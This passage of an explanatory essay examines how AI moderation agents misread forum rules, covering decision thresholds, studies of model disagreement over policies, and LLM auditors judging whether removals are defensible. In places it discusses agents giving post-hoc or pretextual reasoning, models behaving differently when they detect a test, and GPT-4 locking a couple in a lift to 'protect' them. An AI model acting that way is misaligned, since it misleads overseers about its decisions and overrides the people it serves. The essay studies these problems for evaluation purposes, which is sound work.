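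They could also add the sentence "Stories about past advice are welcome" to the rule. If the agent still removes stories, its reading of "advice" probably didn't cause the removals. To check for a pretext, they could submit two versions of the same story, one mocking a doctor and the other mocking the agent's maker. Finally, they could replace the agent's written reasoning with an argument for leaving the post up and have it continue. If it still removes the post, the written reasoning probably had little influence on the decision.

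These experiments require the same version of the model and the full prompt it had at the time, so the deployer has to keep both. Even then, the experiments show how the agent behaves when tested, and a model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently. They are still better evidence than asking the agent whether it meant what it wrote, because its answer would be open to the same doubt as its original reasoning.

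The agent may also have had no settled reading of the rule. Suppose the owners run it twenty times on the strangest-advice post, and it removes the post eleven times for four different reasons. It would be odd to call the original removal an honest mistake, but it wasn't a lie either. In a criminal trial, a defendant who may have honestly held a mistaken belief gets the benefit of the doubt. This protects people from wrongful punishment, so there is little reason to extend it to an agent that nobody will punish.

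A more serious problem for the honest test is that its main safeguard is likely to fail. Godwin and Fulford rely on panels to disbelieve officers who claim to have held absurd beliefs, which works fairly well because panel members know what people usually believe. But a language model can interpret a difficult statute correctly and then misread a simple forum rule in a way no human moderator would. An absurd reading is therefore poor evidence of a pretext, and the honest test could excuse the model's strangest mistakes.

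### Who is the reasonable actor?

A test of reasonableness needs someone to compare the agent with, and one candidate is a trained human moderator. Members know roughly what to expect from a person, and a platform should not be able to lower its standards by replacing its moderators with an agent. But human moderators get tired and forget rules, and an agent with the whole rulebook in its prompt shouldn't be excused for overlooking an exception just because a person might have. It would also be unfair to blame an agent for not knowing customs that human moderators pick up over the years, if nobody told the agent about them.

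Another option is to compare the agent with the best available AI system. This standard would rise as the technology improved, but too fast to be fair, because an agent could become unreasonable as soon as another company released a better model. The standard could also be too lenient, since the best system might share a misreading with all the others. Comparing systems seems more useful for judging the deployer, who chose which one to use, but the standard of care for companies is a separate question.

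A better standard of comparison is a careful agent with the same time and documents. This is close to *O'Hara*, and it takes account of urgency without excusing carelessness. An agent with an hour to consider a forum post should look up past rulings on similar posts, but one with two seconds to stop a command from deleting a database can't study the whole company handbook.

The *O'Hara* approach needs one change. It counts only the information in the officer's mind, so an agent that never opened the forum's help page would escape blame for missing what was on it. An agent should be judged against the information in every document it could have opened in the time it had, but not in documents the owners never supplied, because the owners are responsible for that failure. Lord Scott similarly suggested in *Ashley* that a third party whose false information caused the mistake might have to share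 liability.

People also have to decide what "careful" means without asking the same model again. If the test were whether another copy of the agent would have read the rule the same way, any consistent misreading would count as reasonable. The owners could instead give the rule, the post and the available documents to several competent people who don't know what the agent decided. If none of them thinks the agent's reading is possible, it probably wasn't reasonable. It wouldn't matter that these people work more slowly than the agent, because they would be helping to judge what the text can support.

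### When should the agent act on its own reading?

A careful agent also considers how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the owners decide that a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a correct removal does good. If a correct removal scores 1, a wrongful removal scores −4 and leaving the post up scores 0. When the probability of a violation is p, the expected value of removing the post is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so the agent should remove a post on its own only if it is more than 80 percent sure of a violation.

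Suppose the agent has to decide on the statin post before the appeals team has ruled on such posts. The member who wrote it mentioned a hospital appointment last week, so the agent is 90 percent sure that they plan to act on the answers. It is 80 percent sure that the advice rule covers asking for other people's stories for that purpose. The post breaks the rule only if the agent is right about both. If the two doubts are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Removing the post would have an expected value of −0.4, so the agent should refer the post to the owners.

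An agent that considered the two questions separately could easily miss this, because it is fairly confident about each. The agent doesn't get above the threshold whether or not the two doubts are independent. The probability that it is right about both can't be higher than 80 percent, its confidence in the reading alone. Nor can it be lower than 70 percent, because the chances of error are 10 and 20 percent, which add up to 30.

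The calculation also suggests that the agent should ask the owners about the rule rather than ask the member about their plans. If the owners confirm its reading, which is 80 percent likely, the agent will be 90 percent sure of a violation and can remove the post, with an expected value of 0.5. Asking them is therefore worth 0.4 on average, minus the value of the time they spend answering. If the agent instead found out exactly what the member was planning, it would be at most 80 percent sure of a violation and would still have no reason to remove the post. The owners' answer will also apply to every later post of the same kind, while the member's would settle only one case.

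The threshold depends on the stakes. If a post seems to reveal someone's home address, a correct removal might do 20 units of good, while a wrongful one still does 4 units of harm. The agent should remove the post if it is more than about 17 percent sure that removal is correct, which is 4 divided by 20 + 4.

This works only if the agent's confidence figures are reliable, meaning that the readings it rates at 80 percent are correct about 80 percent of the time. The owners can check this by reviewing a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up. Appeals alone are not enough, because many members never appeal. If only 60 percent of the readings it rates at 80 percent are correct, the probability of a violation in the statin case falls to about 54 percent.

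Suppose the agent removes the statin post anyway, at 72 percent confidence. It may honestly believe that the post breaks the rule, since it thinks a violation is much more likely than not. But a careful agent with time to ask would have referred the post. Even if the appeals team later upholds this removal, an agent that removes a hundred posts at that confidence will be wrong about 28 of them.

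## How do automated systems come to misread written rules?

Until recently, a computer could apply a written rule only after a programmer had turned it into code. If the programmer misunderstood the rule, the program repeated the mistake in every case.

*Technological Due Process*, Citron's 2008 law review article, describes how programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another violated Colorado law by cutting off food stamps for people with past drug problems. Others were too generous, such as one that gave food stamps to students who worked less than the required twenty hours a week. In those years the system made hundreds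 of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

The cancer rule took about two years to fix, even though newspapers had reported it. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered false data to get the right results, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Citron took the incorrect rules from the state's own notes on its corrections, so the count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Some of the wrong decisions may also have had other causes.

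Programmers can disagree about how to apply even a rule as simple as a speed limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed on an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

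Programmers writing software to enforce a speed limit knew what the limit was, but they had to decide whether a minute of speeding was one offence or a new one at every reading, and whether to forgive small excesses. On hills the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set correctly. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the programmers were asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, only one said yes, and she wanted a secret exemption.

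Because the law left the question open, most of these programs did not misread the law. Police officers can settle such questions case by case, but programmers have to settle them in advance. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that some of this indeterminacy is worth preserving. The experiment shows how widely readings can vary, but not how many were wrong. The programmers had no legal training, so traffic lawyers might have agreed with each other more.

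### Five models and 56 rules

When a language model takes the policy as text, no programmer has to translate the policy into code. But the model has to interpret the policy each time it judges a post, and different models may interpret it differently.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often this happens. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models and reworded them as plain requirements, for example that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity". Five openly available models then judged whether the chatbot's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

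The measure of disagreement was entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and rises to one when they split evenly. If a share p of the judges think a reply complies, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). One dissenter among five gives 0.72, and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about wanting only what benefits humanity, they disagreed in more than 85 percent. A single dissenter counts as disagreement, so even occasional dissent can produce the first figure. If each model independently gave the less common verdict 13 percent of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations. For disagreement to reach 85 percent, each would have to give that verdict about a third of the time, which is a lot for a yes-or-no question.

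On average, all five models tested by He and colleagues leaned towards reading rules broadly, by their purpose, though one might expect software to read them too literally. Most of the models did read a few rules narrowly, by their text. The researchers told each model to read a rule either narrowly or broadly. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict matched the one the model gave without any instruction.

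An extreme example comes from a dialogue in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. The prompt described a deadly virus, a lockdown and a couple who wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe.

Reading a rule broadly can fail to serve its purpose. The forum agent reads "advice" so broadly that it removes funny stories about doctors, which the rule was never meant to cover. An agent that reads an exception to a ban too broadly makes the opposite mistake and leaves up posts it should remove.

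### Do reading instructions help?

He and colleagues next tried to reduce the disagreement by telling the models how to interpret the rules. Besides the narrow and broad instructions, they wrote ten instructions based on the canons of construction, rules of thumb that judges use to interpret statutes. They tested all twelve on the five rules the models had disagreed about most, using 5,000 conversations.

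Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, but which instructions reduced it depended on the rule. Many reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did for the one about humanity's benefit. A forum that added "read the rules narrowly" to its prompt could not expect every rule to become clearer.

The experiment may somewhat overstate how well the instructions work. Because He and colleagues chose the rules with the most disagreement under the original prompt, almost any change to the prompt might have reduced it. They also reason that allowing fewer interpretations cannot increase disagreement, but sometimes it can. Suppose eleven permitted readings would leave a post up and one would remove it. Ruling out ten of the eleven turns near-agreement into an even split. Giving every model the same instruction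 avoids this problem only if they all follow it the same way.

### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy was to reword the rules. He et al. had the model Qwen2.5-32B judge each conversation under all twelve reading instructions and picked the five rules on which its verdicts varied most. A smaller model then proposed new wordings for them.

The first method gave the smaller model three conversations on which the verdicts had disagreed and had it write ten revisions of the rule. The revision that produced the least disagreement became the starting point for the next round, for up to ten rounds. The second method trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the verdicts agreed and when the new wording stayed close to the old. The table gives the best revision of each rule and its average entropy over 5,000 conversations that neither method had used.

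| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
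| Overall threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements. One dissenting verdict out of twelve in every conversation would produce an average of 0.413, while a single dissent in about one conversation in twelve would produce 0.033.

Three of the revisions replace a duty to act with a prohibition, which probably explains much of the gain. Under the original rule, a strict reader might fail a reply about pasta because it does nothing to oppose torture, but nobody would think it promotes torture. The new rule is also weaker, because a chatbot that politely changes the subject when a user praises torture still complies.

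Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in these five revisions. But He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can shift a rule's meaning and consistent verdicts may not be what the rule's author wanted. The forum owners' badly written rule against any question about professional advice would probably score very well on this measure, even though it removes the funny stories.

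Neumann and colleagues expect communities to face this kind of pressure, which would make their guidelines drift towards whatever an AI system can apply. Citron raised a similar concern that government agencies may choose simple policies because they are easy to code, even when there are good reasons for more nuanced ones.

To find unclear passages in a policy, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model restate it in different words with the same meaning, then labelled the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, they looked for an ambiguity in the policy and revised it, repeating this until the two versions gave nearly the same results. A forum could do the same with a few hundred old posts. A mismatch does not prove that the rule is unclear, though, since a model may react to differences in wording that no human reader would notice.

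In their study, He and colleagues tested the rewritten rules on only one model, with twelve instructions, so different models might still disagree about what those rules mean. Even if all five models agree about a rule, they may all be wrong. The models were also fairly small and were released in 2024 and 2025, so current systems may disagree less often, or about different rules.

### Reacting to a word

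A model can also reach a verdict without relying much on the policy's text. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn that when a policy is vague, a model can succeed by using cultural associations about what seems offensive. This approach fails when a post looks offensive but breaks no rule.

Reclaimed slurs are a good test, because members of the group that a slur once targeted may use it among themselves with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) collected verdicts from eight systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Four systems were general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard).

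None of the systems agreed reliably with the community. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the three slurs combined, scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Scores were lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black communities, with nearly every system below zero. As a group, the moderation systems did no better than the general ones.

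Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Affectionate use of a slur within the group does neither, so the letter of the policy allows it. The system still often flagged such posts, usually in the same category as hateful ones. This error resembles that of a forum agent that removes every post containing the word "doctor". ShieldGemma is a better example of following the letter of a policy against its purpose, because its policy explicitly mentions racial slurs and a literal reader could think that any use of one is banned.

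### Reasons that come after the verdict

Chance and Chang then gave the systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma got better at identifying reclaimed posts, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not be steered this way.

The systems that wrote explanations began to use words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie", "pride" and "low opinion", none of which had been among their most characteristic terms before. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

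That seems right for these models, although there is no common scale for comparing a changed label with changed vocabulary. The answer format may be part of the explanation. The basic prompt asked for the label first and the reasoning last. A language model produces its answer in order, so the reasoning came too late to affect the label. Deployers who want the reasoning to affect the label should at least have the model write the reasoning first. They would still need to check that changing the reasoning can change the label.

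ShieldGemma gives a probability that a post breaks the policy, without reasons. Adding a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered this probability by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang read this as a general drop in strictness that made the system no better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the sentence had a little of its intended effect, but it also made the system more likely to miss real abuse.

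Some of the early disagreement may have arisen because the models lacked a fact about who wrote the posts, rather than because they misread the rules. The community members had labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group. The prompt with the definitions told the models to assume this, but the basic prompt did not. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from supplying that fact.

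The test was also small, and the community members often disagreed with one another. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but it is a tool for detecting harmful requests to chatbots, so Chance and Chang had to treat its "harmful request" flag as a verdict of "derogatory". The four general models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence of how often current models make these mistakes. A current model that gives its verdict first could still choose reasons to fit that verdict.

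### Unused rules

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested much newer models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6. They gathered 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled them by hand, and gave the models a policy of 177 rules and about 3,000 words. The policy included definitions of each label, the principles behind the policy, and detailed instructions with exceptions. The detailed instructions came from Hive, a company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels, because the instructions for Bluesky's human moderators are not public.

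Researchers asked models to justify each decision on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and to quote the parts of the policy that supported it. Gemma 4 never cited 89 of the 177 rules (50.3 percent). Qwen 3.5 never cited 84, and 71 rules were cited by neither model.

The models did not necessarily ignore half of the policy. Many rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and half of the 177 were statements of principle and guidelines on protected expression, which a human moderator might rarely cite either. A model can also use a rule without quoting it, or quote one that did not affect its decision.

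Another of their experiments is better evidence that the models used the detailed rules. When the prompt contained only the label definitions, the models flagged far more posts in a random sample than the human reviewers did. Adding the detailed instructions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and brought their verdicts closer to the reviewers'. A deployer who leaves out the exceptions to save space is therefore likely to cause wrongful removals.

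Even with the full policy, the models produced false positives, flagging posts that broke no rule. The reviewers considered only 2.7 percent of the random posts unsafe. They considered 45 percent of the posts flagged by Gemini 3.5 safe and 69 percent of those flagged by GPT-5.6, with the other two models in between. The reviewers were the researchers themselves, not professional moderators, and they did not distinguish false positives caused by misreading a rule from those caused by misunderstanding a post.

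Training on one policy can also make it harder for a model to follow another. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which its makers had trained on a fixed list of harms, on posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities, in which the reviewers had found nothing unsafe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3 percent of these posts under its own list and 4.5 percent when given the Bluesky policy. The general model it was built from flagged 2.0 percent under the same policy. Giving Llama Guard 4 the policy text greatly reduced its false flags, but its earlier training still seemed to affect its verdicts.

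### Was the exception ignored?

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed, and when they did, they tended to cite the same rules. The correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 when their decisions matched and 0.58 when they differed. In one common disagreement, Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" while Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe. Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions.

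Gemma 4 may have ignored an exception that covered the post, or Qwen 3.5 may have misread the policy by applying an exception that didn't. When two of the researchers independently judged the disagreements over rudeness, they agreed on which model had made the better decision in only 40 percent of cases.

The citations also cannot show what caused the verdicts. Gemma 4 may have called a post rude because it gave too much weight to the definition, or it may have chosen the verdict first and then cited a rule to support it. Either would produce the same pattern of selective citation.

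A better test would be to delete the exception from the prompt and run the same posts again. Suppose the forum's advice rule has an exception for stories about past advice, and the agent removes such stories anyway. If it removes just as many without the exception, the exception was having no effect. If it removes many more, the agent was using the exception but reading it too narrowly, and the owners should try explaining more clearly which stories it covers.

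## How can a misreading be told from a defensible reading of an unclear rule?

Developers usually test a moderation agent by counting how often its decisions match a human moderator's. This is a good test when a rule has one correct answer. But suppose the forum's moderator left the statin post up and the agent removed it. That would count as an error, although the text of the advice rule can support either decision. If both removed the post about the strangest advice a doctor ever gave, that would count as a success, although both misread the rule.

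Human moderators often disagree with one another or with their own tools. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public moderation logs, ending in November 2022, from 24 Reddit communities. In about one case in seven, one moderator had removed a comment and another had approved it. In many of these disputes, a keyword filter had removed something harmless and a person had restored it. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren" to a ban on transgender topics. Most of the communities were political, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

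Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as correct and asked six language models to predict it. The best model scored 0.61 on comments that human moderators handled without a dispute and 0.51 on comments they disputed among themselves, on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5. The lower score could mean that some disputed comments had no single right answer, but they may also just be harder to understand.

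Agreement is a fairer test on large platforms with strict codes for front-line reviewers than on a forum with a five-word rule, which leaves much more open to interpretation. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that classifiers on these large platforms learn to predict what a reviewer following the code would decide.

### Can the decision be derived from the rules?

In April 2026, two Reddit employees proposed a different test in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026). A second model audits the first one's decisions. It receives the post, the platform's rules, the community's rules, past decisions and the decision under review. It checks whether the decision follows from this material alone, rather than deciding the case afresh.

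The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, first writes out an argument and cites a rule. It then rates the weight of past decisions and does an "inverse check" of whether the rules would also support the opposite decision. It assigns one of three levels only after these steps.

1. A decision is robustly defensible if an explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises it.
2. A decision is plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support it.
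3. A decision is indefensible if no explicit rule authorises it, if the post complies with the literal terms of the cited rule, or if the argument relies on concepts that the rules don't contain.

Two indexes summarise the results.

Defensibility Index = (robustly defensible decisions + plausibly defensible decisions) ÷ all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions for which the auditor answers yes to the inverse check ÷ all decisions

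O'Herlihy and Català want the Defensibility Index to be at least 90 percent and the Ambiguity Index to be at most 15 percent.

### The statin post at three levels

Suppose the forum's agent removes the post "Has anyone's doctor told them to stop taking statins before an operation?" The removal is plausibly defensible under the rule "No questions seeking professional advice". It would be robustly defensible if the owners had added "This includes asking what other people's doctors told them", and indefensible if they had instead added "You may ask what other people's doctors told them". The post and the decision are the same in all three cases, so whether a decision is defensible depends on the text of the rule.

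Suppose that under the original rule the agent removes three posts: the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets (robustly defensible), the statin post (plausibly defensible) and the strangest-advice post (indefensible). Its Defensibility Index is two out of three. The Ambiguity Index ought to be one out of three, since the rule is unclear only about statins. But the rules also support leaving the strangest-advice post up, the opposite of the agent's decision, so a correct auditor would answer yes to the inverse check for two of the three posts.

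The same thing happened in the Reddit study. In repeated runs on a random sample, the auditor answered yes to the inverse check for 86 to 90 percent of the decisions it rated indefensible. These made up about 30 percent of the decisions the index counted as ambiguous. A high Ambiguity Index can therefore mean that the rules are unclear or that the agent is misreading clear ones.

### What the auditor found on Reddit

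O'Herlihy and Català audited more than 193,000 model decisions, none of which affected a live post. One of their two main samples represented ordinary traffic, with 26,902 decisions from 398 communities. The other had 19,899 decisions and included extra contested cases.

| Measure | Random sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
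| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Agreed with the human but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

In the contested sample, the model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The auditor rated 1,311 of the model's decisions in these cases (19.4 percent) indefensible and the other 5,449 defensible. O'Herlihy and Català say that in some of the defensible cases the rules allowed both outcomes, and in others the human enforced an unwritten norm. They do not say how many cases were of each kind, which matters because an agent that goes against a forum's settled practice may be wrong even if the written rules support its decision.

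The gap between agreement and defensibility is also smaller than it appears in the table. F1 is twice the number of shared removals, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disagreements. It leaves out posts that both the model and the human left up, which the Defensibility Index includes. With 6,760 disagreements, an F1 of 54.3 percent implies about 4,000 shared removals and 9,100 shared approvals, so the model and the humans made the same decision about 66 percent of the time. Using that rate instead of F1 reduces the gap in the contested sample from 33 points to about 21.

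The auditor rated about 2,500 decisions in the contested sample indefensible, yet nearly half of them matched the human's decision. Owners who reviewed only the disagreements would miss these. Disagreements are still a sensible place to start reviewing, because about 19 percent of them were indefensible, compared with about 9 percent of the agreements.

An agent can easily get a high Defensibility Index if most posts are harmless, because leaving a post up is defensible whenever no rule forbids it. In the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues, reviewers thought only 2.7 percent of random posts were unsafe, so an agent that did nothing could have scored about 97 percent. An owner who wants to know whether an agent misreads rules should calculate the index for removals alone.

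### The same decisions under longer rules

Rule 8 of r/AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest communities, has the same wording as the forum's advice rule. The community's moderators have spent more than a decade adding detail to their rules. O'Herlihy and Català used this detail to audit 37,286 decisions three times, changing only how much of the rule text the auditor received. The shortest version had only the headings, the next added the short descriptions and examples from the community's sidebar, and the longest had the full text with exceptions and worked examples.

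The Ambiguity Index fell from 18.2 percent with the headings to 8.8 percent with the descriptions and 7.4 percent with the full text. The Defensibility Index rose only from 97.4 to 98.1 percent. Most of the change was in removals, which makes sense because a removal needs a rule that authorises it. Among removals, ambiguity fell from 32.0 to 10.2 percent and the robustly defensible share rose from 48.5 to 74.6 percent.

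A few sentences of description accounted for most of the fall in ambiguity, which is encouraging for owners. Adding them is also less risky than rewriting an unclear rule, because rewriting can change what the rule requires. But the result comes from a single community with unusually well-developed rules. It also shows only that the auditor found the cases clearer, and the auditor could have become more certain of a wrong answer.

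The experiment suggests that the forum's owners could separate the agent's mistakes from their own by auditing a removal twice, once against the text in the agent's prompt and once against the forum's full rules. If the removal is defensible under the prompt but not under the full rules, the owners left something out of the prompt, like the police department whose laptops lacked the exception for cyclists turning left. If it is indefensible under both, the agent probably misread the rule.

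### What if the auditor misreads the rule too?

An auditor that also reads "advice" to include funny stories will approve the removal of the strangest-advice post. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this problem in tests where one model grades another's answers. The grading model accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, so it overrates models less accurate than itself.

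Using an auditor from another company does not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. A group of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provides about as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The correlation here was 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

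*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared models whose task was closer to an auditor's than a forum moderator's, because all of them received identical written criteria. When a classifier called Jev was confidently wrong, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. On graded criteria, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, so some of the apparent errors could be faithful readings of the text.

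In one of the Reddit study's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both made the decisions and acted as the auditor. O'Herlihy and Català give four replies to the worry that their indexes measure only the auditor's preferences.

The first reply is that an auditor that favored the model's decisions would have produced a low Defensibility Index. This is backwards, since such an auditor would approve more of the decisions and raise the index. The second reply is that the auditor's verdicts changed with the rule text. That shows the auditor used the text, but it could still have misread it. Another reply is that cases with a yes on the inverse check also had less stable audit scores. This is weak too, because both measurements come from the same model.

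The best reply is that the auditor's ratings tend to agree with people's. In a survey, 121 people rated how defensible the decisions in 30 cases were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. This is evidence that the auditor measures something people recognise. But with only 30 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, and the sample could easily be missing a few common misreadings.

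People may not provide a firm standard either. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, human judges compared conflicting decisions by two models. They agreed little when asked which decision was better (Cohen's kappa = 0.27), and no more when asked which had more support in the policy (0.25).

The auditor's verdicts also varied when it judged the same case repeatedly. O'Herlihy and Català ran it a thousand times on each of 100 contested cases. In 44 of them, it rated the decision indefensible in between 10 and 90 percent of runs. They attribute this variation to unclear rules, because the difference between stable and unstable cases persisted when they made the model's output more random. But a model that has persistent trouble interpreting a clear rule could produce the same pattern.

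A different auditor could give very different figures. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged the same 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent, and OpenAI's o3 35.5 percent. Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not oversights. In *SpecEval* (2025), two judges' scores for the same model could differ by more than nine points, and an earlier Gemini Flash model was the most lenient judge. This is only weak evidence that Reddit's auditor was lenient, but a nine-point difference could easily move a community across the 90 percent threshold.

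### Real rules, stretched too far

The most worrying result for detecting misreadings comes from a test in which O'Herlihy and Català gave the auditor 77 decisions with made-up grounds and added a second check that looked for the cited words in the actual rules. The checks easily caught invented rules. The justifications that got through cited a real rule but applied it to something it did not cover. The paper is inconsistent about how many got through, with figures that imply both 23 and 39.

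An agent that misreads a rule usually still cites a real rule accurately. For example, the agent that removes the post asking for stories about the strangest advice correctly quotes a rule about professional advice. Comparing the wording of the post and the rule cannot reveal that asking for stories about advice is different from seeking it.

The auditor must also recognise when a case is undecided. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on whether a platform's policy settled a case or left it open until someone supplied a missing fact, such as whether an image had a medical purpose. The best model scored 64.5 out of 100. The test covers only missing facts, but an auditor also needs to distinguish them from unclear wording. If the statin post is undecided because nobody knows whether its author is about to have an operation, rewording the rule will not settle the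 case.

A fairer audit would hide the agent's decision from the auditor. The owners could ask separately whether the rules support removing the post and whether they support leaving it up. If both decisions are defensible, the rule is unclear. If only leaving it up is defensible and the agent removed it, the agent misread the rule. This takes two audits per post, but it gives the auditor no decision to rationalise and avoids counting obvious mistakes as ambiguity.

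The owners should also slip in old posts whose correct outcome they have already settled, paired with deliberately wrong decisions. The share of these wrong decisions that the auditor accepts estimates how many misreadings it will miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. They also found that adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of about 1.9 judges to 3.8. The smaller models were much less accurate, but they made different mistakes.

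### Where could an agent act alone?

O'Herlihy and Català propose letting an agent enforce rules on its own only in communities where it meets both targets over at least 25 decisions, and having people decide the rest. They calculate that this would automate 78.6 percent of decisions and reduce risk by 64.9 percent.

The second figure is misleading. They report that the share of indefensible decisions falls from 5.66 to 2.72 percent, and (5.66 − 2.72) ÷ 5.66 is only 52 percent. The 64.9 percent seems to come from another calculation, which also reproduces their figures for looser and stricter limits. It multiplies the share of communities that pass by the rate of indefensible decisions in them, then compares the result with a starting rate of about 6.09 percent:

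1 − (0.774 × 2.76) ÷ 6.09 = 0.649

This measure counts every decision handed to a person as a risk removed, but people also make indefensible decisions. By this measure, an agent that enforced nothing would reduce risk by 100 percent. The 52 percent figure is a better guide to how much safer the average automated decision becomes.

Even that may be too optimistic. O'Herlihy and Català chose the limits using the same data on which they measured the improvement, and 25 decisions is a small sample. If 15 percent of an agent's decisions in a community were indefensible, about a quarter of samples of 25 would contain two or fewer of them by chance, and the agent would still meet the defensibility target.

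The researchers' employer, Reddit, also has an interest in the answer, since it looks much better if a disagreement counts as defensible than as an error. Reddit had not put the method into production when they wrote. In August 2026 it announced Rules Hub, a tool in which a language model judges whether a post breaks a community's rules. Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators still write the rules and can choose whether the tool flags posts or removes them automatically. They can also try a rule on old posts first. Reddit says the tool is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

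### Is a defensible reading a reasonable one?

A reasonable mistake is often also a defensible reading of the rule, but not always. For example, a forum's help page might wrongly say that stories about doctors are banned. A moderator that relies on the page and removes them makes a reasonable mistake, but an auditor that sees only the rule would call the removal indefensible.

The opposite case is more common for an agent. Suppose it has plenty of time and can reach the owners, but removes the statin post without asking them. The rule's text can support removal, so the Defensibility Index gives the decision full credit, although a careful agent would have asked. The index also doesn't distinguish an agent that considered the rule properly from one that picked a reading at random.

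In this respect, the index is too lenient. Its definition of "plausibly defensible" sounds almost as strict as Kagan's test for police officers, which she expected misreadings to pass only rarely. But the auditor's answers to the inverse check imply that between a fifth and a quarter of the decisions in the random sample fell into this category. In about 40 percent of those, the auditor also answered that the rules would not support the opposite decision, which is hard to reconcile with calling the rules ambiguous.

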